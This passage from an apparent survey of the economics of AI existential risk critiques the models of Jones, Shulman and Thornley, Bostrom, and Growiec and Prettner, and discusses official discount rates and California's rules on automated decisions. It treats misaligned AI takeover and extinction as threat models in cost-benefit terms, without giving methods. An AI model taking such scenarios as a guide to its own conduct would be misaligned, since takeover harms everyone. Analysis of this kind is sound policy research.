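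### A problem with the units

The 15.8% result conflicts with other figures in the paper. Over ten years it adds up to 1.58 times a year's GDP, yet Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at only 60% of a year's GDP. A simpler calculation also shows that the spending would cost more than its benefit is worth. Spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life.

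The likely cause is that he mixed yearly and ten-year units. He measures income and spending over the whole ten-year period but values life in single years of consumption, which makes a life look ten times too valuable. The error is easiest to see in his test for whether any spending is worthwhile. He multiplies the effectiveness of a year's GDP (0.5) by the number of years (10) and the value of the removable risk (0.6), gets 3, and concludes that spending is worthwhile because the result is greater than 1. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much as one year, so the 10 should drop out, leaving 0.3.

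Two economists' formal comments on the paper, Chevalier's *Existential AI risk* (2025) and Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), do not mention the problem. The table gives the best yearly spending as a share of GDP, recalculated from the same equation with one unit used throughout. Jones did not publish these figures.

| Discount rate | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% | Lowest risk at which any spending pays |
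|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| 3% | 0 | 6.2% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| 7% | 0 | 1.9% | 9.6% | 4.2% |

Jones's published spending shares therefore fit risks ten times larger than the ones he attaches to them. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate can still justify spending 15.8% of GDP, but at a risk of 1% they should spend nothing unless they know of more effective measures than Jones assumes. The discount rate also matters more than it first seemed to when the risk is close to the threshold. At a risk of 5%, a 7% discount rate removes more than three quarters of the spending.

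The rough product also shrinks, from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year. It stays above zero because it implies that the first dollars spent on safety are extremely effective. That effectiveness is one of the main uncertainties about AI safety spending.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask the more modest question of whether a particular package of measures would pass the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about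 17%.

Assuming every decade is equally dangerous, the chance is 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if such a catastrophe happens by then, an American's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk at about 1% over the decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

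Their package includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

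Shulman and Thornley then discount this sum at 7% for the full ten years, as if the government paid all the costs at the start and got all the benefits at the end. The present value is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. With the assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

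AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. The case for pandemic prevention doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. AI catastrophes have no comparable historical record, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of all.

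The same test can still be applied to the AI part alone. At $7 million a life and a 7% discount rate, spending $10 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the coming decade by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century comes to about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to reduce the risk from AI by roughly one part in 700. This condition is far easier to meet than the one in Jones's model, where spending has to stay worthwhile at several percent of GDP.

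### Does longtermism ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to use this test in place of the longtermist argument, which they think would require more sacrifice than most voters in a democracy would accept. According to that argument, the loss if future generations never existed would be so great that almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that acted on this argument might raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. It might also pay researchers to stay out of dangerous fields, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation.

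Under Jones's equation, with the units corrected and a risk of 1%, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing. If they gave future generations a thousand times the weight of everyone now alive, they should spend about 60% of GDP every year for ten years. Longtermists often have much larger future populations in mind.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save the lives of people alive today, so a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would fund them anyway. Further measures would achieve less because they overlap with those already funded. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes into the population, and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance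 lowers the total by half a percentage point if it comes first, but by only a quarter of a point if a measure that halves the other chance is already in place.

Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild, do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would have the government spend only as much on these as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

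The claim that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much is a judgement supported by invented numbers, like those in the pathogen example. The objection that longtermism demands too much applies only to its strong form, since a milder longtermist could give future people some weight without letting their interests override everyone else's. An unpopular policy may also still be right, though Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that a policy no government can sustain won't protect future people either.

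Even if these points remain open, AlgorithmWatch's objection to longtermist arithmetic does not apply to Shulman and Thornley's test, because the test counts only 330 million Americans and discounts the benefit to them at 7%.

### Where the risk estimates come from

Ord arrived at 10% for AI by multiplying two numbers that are his own judgement, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. His estimate also covers existential disasters that most people would survive, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. They may therefore overstate the number of lives that AI safety work would save.

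Jones calls his 1% baseline relatively conservative, citing a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If these figures referred to the next ten years, large spending would still be optimal in his corrected model, but he does not tie them to that period. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade, far below the level at which any spending would be optimal in the corrected model.

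Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists several biases that could distort the survey, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Shulman and Thornley have a similar doubt about an earlier survey, in which small changes of wording produced implausibly large changes in the answers. They argue that precise figures are often unnecessary, because the risk only has to exceed some low value. That is a good defence of their $10 billion for AI, but it doesn't help Jones much, since the critical value in his corrected model is 2.4%.

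Doubt about the probabilities can favour spending more. Lashkari suggests that people may be averse to ambiguity. When such people don't know which probability is correct, they choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible one. Someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% would then plan for 10%. He also notes that the person in Jones's model decides only once, whereas a government can adjust its spending as the technology spreads and it learns about the danger.

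*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. But a 1% risk of extinction doesn't require that assumption, because the other 99% could include misaligned systems that turn out to be harmless. Jones's estimate also includes the risk of people deliberately using AI to make a lethal virus, which doesn't require a misaligned system.

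### What the money would buy

Jones gives no evidence for his assumption about how much risk a year's GDP would remove, or for the other values he tests. He finds that the best level of spending is zero if money is a fifth as effective as in his baseline, if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if the risk is 0.1%. With the units corrected, the best level is also zero in the baseline.

Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a vast number of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they call a low bar. The bar is higher than it sounds, because they estimate that only about 18 or 19 worlds in a thousand have a catastrophe to prevent, and the package has to work in at least one of those.

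In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. At $10 million a life, that spending is worthwhile if it saves 10,000 American lives in expectation. If the risk is 1%, the expected toll is 3.4 million Americans, so the spending would have to eliminate about 1/340 of that risk. Jones's risk function implies that it would save only about 3,800 lives. The first $100 billion would therefore have to be about 2.6 times as effective as he assumes, which is plausible if low-cost, neglected measures such as testing frontier models come first. It is much less plausible that spending would stay that effective at $310 billion a year, which is the minimum Jones recommends according to Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school.

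Large budgets could also do harm. In the comments on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), one reader worries that spending $100 billion a year might leave the world in more danger than spending nothing. The reader's evidence is that many people working to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it. Jones's function excludes this possibility, because in it more money never raises the risk.

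Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to build AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. In Jones's model, people spend money on safety while the technology's progress stays fixed. Other economists, such as Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, weigh the technology's benefits against the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which cites Jones, deals with the pace of AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

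Another reader of the forum post notes that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of $10 million. An American agency would not usually fund those charities. But the same difficulty arises with domestic spending, because neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley compare AI safety with measures against present harms, such as the hiring audit.

### Using the value of a statistical life for extinction

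Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, as in the EPA's example, would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance, and most people could not pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because each additional dollar spent reduces welfare more as consumption falls. The problem is smaller for Shulman and Thornley, whose package lowers each American's risk by only about 1 in 1,800.

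Estimates of the cost of extinction depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) averages $600 trillion, which the judge Richard Posner calculated in 2004 using $50,000 a life, and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world. Eight billion lives at $10 million each, an American value, would come to $80,000 trillion, almost 150 times that average. The American value is too high for most countries, but even a tenth of it would give a total about 15 times the average.

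Chevalier questions whether people regard extinction as the sum of individual deaths, as Jones must assume. She looks at US spending on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone, and estimates that about $3 billion will have lowered the chance of a fatal collision by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, this implies that the government valued each life at around $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones uses.

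Chevalier's calculation treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill the whole American population. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still low. Yet in a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults said that asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. She suggests that people may struggle to judge whether spending on such unlikely events is adequate, and that this would be even harder with AI because the probability is disputed. Her example also weakens Shulman and Thornley's hope that governments will readily extend cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes, since the United States has spent far less on asteroids than that analysis would support.

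Part of the reason may be that one country's spending also protects every other country. Chevalier notes that hardly anyone outside the United States and Europe pays for asteroid defence. A government that funds AI safety research would face the same free-riding. One that slowed its own AI companies might face a worse problem, because other countries could respond by developing risky systems faster. If that happened after an American slowdown, the American government would bear the cost of the delay while its citizens remained in much the same danger.

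## Economic models of whether and when to build risky AI

Slowing AI development delays its benefits as well as its dangers, and Jones's spending model leaves out the delay in benefits. When a model includes it, a high discount rate does not always weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe, because it also reduces the present value of AI's future benefits.

Suppose a new AI system will either kill everyone at launch or give them centuries of healthy life. People would risk losing the next few decades of their lives, and most of the gain would come after that. A higher discount rate shrinks the gain more than the loss, so the gamble looks worse. If the system would instead make people rich at once but might kill their descendants a century later, a higher rate would shrink the loss more and make building the system look better. Climate policy resembles this second gamble because the worst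 damage from climate change comes last.

### Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the gamble of building superintelligence in the hope of longer life. He takes a person-affecting view, so he leaves out people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

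He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

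The calculation does not discount future years. In his later models, Bostrom discounts only for pure time preference, δ, because he counts the chance of dying separately. With a yearly mortality of m, the present value of a person's remaining life is 1/(m + δ) years. At a δ of 3%, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, which lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. But 3% is a high rate for discounting welfare itself, twice Nordhaus's δ and thirty times Stern's.

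### When to launch

A government could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate of 1 in 40. If everyone waits t years, their life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the years they would gain. Here m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400, p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces that risk. With discounting included, the best wait is

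t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + δ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. The table gives the best wait in years, calculated from his formulas, including those for a version in which life after the launch is twice as good as life today.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut in the risk | Same quality of life, no discounting | Same quality, δ of 3% | Twice as good, no discounting | Twice as good, δ of 3% |
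|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1% | 14 | 76 | 13 | 27 |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 11.1 |

The best wait before launch is often short both when safety improves fast and when it barely improves. Fast progress soon makes the AI safe enough to launch, while slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. This is why, without discounting, the best policy is to launch at once when the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year.

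Discounting lengthens the wait before launch when only the length of life matters, because it gives more weight to the years before launch and less to the distant centuries after it. If launch also improves the quality of life, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person minds delaying the improvement more. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting adds about two years to the wait if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it by two and a half years if life becomes twice as good.

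The two effects cancel when life after the launch is 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times as good as life now. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 1.23, so even a modest improvement in life makes an impatient person want to launch sooner. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the threshold is 3.4, which is why discounting lengthens the wait in the table's row for an 80% risk and a 1% cut, even when life becomes twice as good.

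These results assume that people discount at a steady rate. Bostrom points out that they often discount short delays far more steeply than long ones, like someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water. A government with this kind of impatience might keep postponing the launch by a day and never go ahead.

The averages also don't show how people's interests conflict. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date is in about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and in about 14 years for someone with 70 years left. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst-off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch. Here, concern for the worst-off supports taking a larger risk of catastrophe, although it usually leads people to put present harms first.

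That argument works only if the treatments reach the people it is meant to help. If just 1% of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years. In the simple calculation, the highest risk worth taking would then fall from 97% to 25%.

Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the best wait in the case with a 50% risk and a 10% cut would rise from 9.4 years to about 17. Bostrom examines such breakthroughs and agrees that they would favour waiting longer, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

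In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety improves fastest just after researchers have a working system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on assumed rates of safety progress and on developers being willing to stop when their product is most valuable. Bostrom says a company with a technical lead could use it to take extra precautions, but that any such lead is now only a few months.

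He prefers this kind of pause to a government ban because it ends when competitors catch up. A ban could last too long, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or let computing power build up so that development jumps dangerously when it resumes. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully more than evidence that pauses do harm.

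### Faster growth as the reward

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and humanity faces no danger from AI. If AI takes over the main decisions, consumption could grow by 30% a year, but a misaligned system would kill everyone at once.

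The welfare people get from consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

where η is again the speed at which extra consumption loses value. Economists also call it risk aversion, because someone who gains little from being richer won't risk much for it. If p is the chance of extinction, the planner builds the AI when

(1 − p) × W_AI > W_0

where W_AI is total discounted welfare with a well-behaved AI and W_0 is total discounted welfare without one. Growiec and Prettner's preferred case has an η of 1.5 and discounts welfare at 3% a year. The planner then accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. With an η of 1 the limit is 45%, and with an η of 2 it is about 0.001%.

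Here too, the effect of discounting depends on the timing of the danger. At an η of 1, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% lowers the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 69% to 34%, because the rewards of growth come later. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. At an η of 1.5, the planner would accept it only if extinction were at least 613 years away with a 1% discount rate, or at least 118 years away with a 5% rate.

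The sharp fall between an η of 1 and an η of 1.5 occurs because welfare, u(C), can no longer rise without limit. At 1.5, it can never exceed 2, however rich people become. The published results match a starting C of about 47,000, at which welfare is already 1.99, so even infinitely fast growth would add very little and justify a risk of only about 0.36%.

This starting value is hard to defend because it seems to assume that people can survive on $1 a year. Growiec and Prettner define C as a multiple of the consumption a person needs to survive, and 47,000 looks like today's yearly consumption in dollars. At an η of 1.5, a starting C of 47,000 makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. The figure is about 4.5 times in Jones's spending model, where a whole life is worth about 180 years' consumption and a typical person has 40 years left. If survival took $1,000 a year,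 C would start at 47 and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI development. They assume an η of 1, a 1% chance of immediate extinction, and a further 1% chance that an AI that seems safe at first causes extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever to avoid both risks. With 3% discounting and 30% growth, the figure is 25%. With an η above 1, the planner would either not build the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe.

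They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But these percentages are the most that complete safety would be worth, and nobody knows whether 10% of the world's consumption could buy it.

### From 97% to 0.28%

The table shows how the limit changes with the assumptions. The second and fourth rows are recalculations from the published formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
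|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple sum: 1,400 years of life against 40, no discounting | 97% |
| The same sum with welfare discounted at 3% | 44% |
| Growiec and Prettner: growth of 30% against 1.75%, η of 1, discounting at 3% | 45% |
| The same with an η of 1.5 and survival costing $1,000 a year | 9% |
| The same with an η of 1.5, as published | 0.28% |

Discounting explains much of the fall from 97%. The gap between 45% and 0.28% comes instead from η and the assumed cost of survival, because both figures use the same discount rate.

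The rewards also differ, since people gain years of life in Bostrom's sum but only consumption in Growiec and Prettner's model. A hundredth car adds little to a rich person's welfare, while a hundredth year of good health may be worth nearly as much as the fiftieth. Bostrom's later models do let extra years lose some of their value, but his typical setting would lower the limit in the simple sum only from 97% to 93%.

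The models also differ in what people stand to lose. Bostrom assumes that everyone now alive would otherwise die within decades, so a failed launch deprives them of an average of 40 years of life. Growiec and Prettner assume that humanity would otherwise continue forever and keep getting richer, so the same failure destroys an endless future, though discounting limits how much that future counts.

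Jones had already found in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) that the risk worth accepting depends heavily on the kind of reward. He asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. With an η of 1, people should tolerate a total risk of about a third, which is roughly what a yearly risk of 1% adds up to over forty years. The limit falls to about 4% with an η of 2 and about 2% with an η of 3. It becomes much higher again if AI also lowers mortality. For example, halving the death rate would double life expectancy, and someone who cared only about the length of her life would accept up to a 50% risk for that.

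A regulator who wants to use these models therefore has to decide what benefits she expects from AI. If she expects mainly cheaper goods and services, even a few percent risk of catastrophe may be too high. If she expects cures for ageing within her citizens' lifetimes, she could justify a much larger risk, though the medical forecast is at least as speculative as the forecast of catastrophe.

### Waiting when harm cannot be undone

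A planner who expects to learn more about the danger has another reason to wait. In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns over time whether a new technology is dangerous, but may be unable to abandon it once industries depend on it. They find that industries should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

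When a technology could do irreversible harm, waiting to learn more can be better than building it now. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 20% chance of doing irreversible damage of 200. Building it now is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But if a year's delay would reveal whether it is dangerous, society could wait and build it only if it proved safe. At a 3% discount rate, waiting is worth 0.8 × 100/1.03, or about 78. If people could instead switch the technology off at the first sign of trouble, they would lose little by building it now.

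A year rarely settles such a question, however, and in Bostrom's model 2.5% of the people waiting die in that time. One version of the model includes learning. The system's starting risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. These tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. They also help only if developers would act on a failure.

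### Objections to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, calls Bostrom's case for speed reckless. His main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after spending decades stressing the enormous number who may live later.

Even a little concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% each year, the best launch date without discounting leaves a 19% chance that everyone dies. If existing people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, lowering it from about 910 to 819 years, to improve humanity's chance of survival, they could wait almost 20 years and the risk would fall to about 6%.

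Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom has no evidence that they would accept. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, and argues that wishes to protect the young and the old roughly cancel out. His argument doesn't account for people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

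Consent matters to Häggström for a similar reason. A patient can refuse risky surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. He thinks requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Calculating average life expectancy can't replace that consent, because it shows only whether a gamble would benefit people and can't establish who has the right to take it for them.

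Häggström also accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that readers may take as advice to hurry, while conveniently leaving himself able to reply that he only worked out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view after weighing everything, but that it deserves study as one part of a more complex ethics. He adds that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. But a government can favour present citizens and still consider extinction worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

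One reader of the paper made the moral objection by describing a different bargain. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as from a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and slightly more than the 40 years people have now. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Almost everyone would find the bargain monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares at all about future people should think the launch is worse.

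Bostrom replied that the simple calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models add considerations it leaves out. He also thinks that actively killing people may be different from letting technology advance, and that choosing the victims by lottery would still produce very unequal outcomes. The first distinction may help defend a government that fails to stop a launch, but it does little to defend the company that carries one out. Equality is also a weak reason to prefer an outcome in which everyone dies.

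His point about the simple sum is fair, but the paper's abstract concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The reader's objection also applies to the later models, though the numbers are smaller. In the timing model, launching at the best date with a 19% risk remaining corresponds to killing about 1.5 billion people so that the rest can live for centuries.

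## Official discounting rules and cost-benefit studies of AI regulation

Economists who model AI risk can choose any discount rate they can defend, but officials usually have to use rates their government prescribes. For American agencies, these rates are in Circular A-4, a guide to cost-benefit analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

### Circular A-4

Under the 2003 version of the circular, agencies calculate a rule's costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. As the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains, the 3% rate is the "social rate of time preference", the rate at which people trade consumption now for consumption later. OMB estimated it from government bond returns. The 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital, so it measures what businesses lose when a rule makes them spend money they would have invested. If a rule has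 important effects on later generations, an agency may add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

OMB proposed a default discount rate of 1.7% in April 2023 and settled on 2% in November, as Xie recounts in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The rate dropped to about 1.1% for effects in the distant future, in line with Weitzman's argument for declining rates. Bergeson and Hutton point out that OIRA reached 2% by almost the same method it used in 2003, with updated numbers. Bond returns had fallen since then. OMB also dropped 7% as a standard rate and told agencies to estimate a rule's effects on investment separately.

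In *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards*, the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for stricter pollution rules, welcomed the change partly because it gave more weight to future generations. The economist Joseph Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, also supported a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026). The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, had concerns about the lower rate but conceded that OMB's method was defensible.

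The argument for keeping 7% is that compliance costs can displace profitable investment. But using 7% for everything assumes that every dollar of cost and benefit affects investment, when much of the effect is on people's consumption. The choice of rate can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion today and prevents an expected loss of $3 billion in thirty years. The benefit is worth $1.66 billion today at 2%, $1.24 billion at 3% and $390 million at 7%, so the rule fails only at 7%. If the loss would come in ten years, the rule passes at all three rates.

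On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which required OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the 2023 version's lower discount rate had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 but to most final rules only since 1 January 2025, a month before the order. The 2003 rates still applied in 2026. OMB (2026) updated the discount rates in a different circular that March but stated that the new rates did not apply to regulatory analysis.

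Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the cost of new rules with savings elsewhere. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains how agencies compare these costs and savings, using a 7% discount rate and assuming that most rules last forever. Under this method, a rule that costs $200 million every year has a present-value cost of $2.9 billion, while a one-time saving of $200 million counts as $14 million a year.

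The discount rate affects how permanent costs compare with temporary savings in this accounting, although OIRA argues that it favours neither side because costs and savings can come in any order. At 3%, the same permanent cost would have a present value of $6.7 billion, so an agency would need more than twice the one-off savings to offset it. The larger difficulty for AI safety is that this accounting covers only costs and cost savings. If an agency required tests that prevented an attack, the lives saved would count in its ordinary cost-benefit analysis but not towards the required offset.

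### British and European rates

The UK Treasury introduced a discount rate of 3.5% in the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its guide to appraisal, and kept it in the 2022 edition. The rate falls in steps after 30 years, reaching 1% after 300 years. The rate for effects on health and life starts at 1.5%, because the Treasury assumes that a year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. The European Commission's 2023 toolbox for assessing new laws recommends 3%, down from 4% in earlier guidance.

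The table shows what a harm of 100 units is worth today at each rate. The American figure for 2% leaves out the lower rates for the distant future, which would raise the last column slightly.

| Official rate | Harm in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 7% | 51 | 13 | 0.1 |
| United States and European Union, 3% | 74 | 41 | 5 |
| United States in the 2023 version, 2% | 82 | 55 | 14 |
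| United Kingdom, general rate | 71 | 36 | 5 |
| United Kingdom, health and life | 86 | 64 | 28 |

The British rules could affect the regulator's choice between the hiring audit and frontier testing. She would discount an applicant's lost wages at 3.5% a year but deaths in an attack at 1.5%. Over thirty years, the lower rate gives the deaths nearly 80% more weight relative to the wages than a single rate would.

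The Green Book's 3.5% discount rate comprises 2% for economic growth, 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for the chance that a catastrophe wipes out or radically changes a policy's returns. The 1% is ten times Stern's allowance for extinction, though it also covers less severe disasters. It reduces the weight of a benefit ten years away by about a tenth. A British official assessing frontier AI testing would need to exclude from the 1% the danger that testing is meant to reduce.

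The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, has proposed a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects. Compared with a 3% rate, this would give a catastrophe a century away about nineteen times as much weight, but one expected in ten years only about a third more. The proposal would therefore have the most effect on the weight given to dangers further off than those Coxon and Hubinger describe.

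A zero rate also has awkward consequences. A permanent loss of $1 million a year has a present value of $33 million at 3% but an infinite one at zero, so preventing the permanent loss of a single pond could justify any finite expense. Deaths are also irreversible, so the zero rate would apply to ordinary road accidents and give catastrophe no special weight.

Discounting money but not lives creates a further problem, which Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983. If $1 billion saves 100 lives today, a government could invest the money at 3% and save 134 lives in ten years at the same cost per life. It would then have the same reason to wait again, and might never save anyone. This objection is weaker for extinction, because a government can't prevent a disaster after it has happened. An analyst can also account for irreversibility without changing the discount rate, by estimating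 what society would gain from waiting until it knows more.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has produced a detailed cost-benefit study of its rules on AI systems already in use. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*, the agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They require certain businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess the privacy risks of some uses of personal data. A business that lets software make significant decisions, such as whom to hire, must also tell people about it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

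California requires a full economic assessment of any rule with an impact above $50 million in a year. The agency commissioned one from Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. They covered the ten years from 2027 to 2036 and estimated first-year costs of $3.5 billion, including $835 million for automated decisions. For automated decisions, they assumed that a software developer paid $91.14 an hour would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for sixty working days, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810 for each business.

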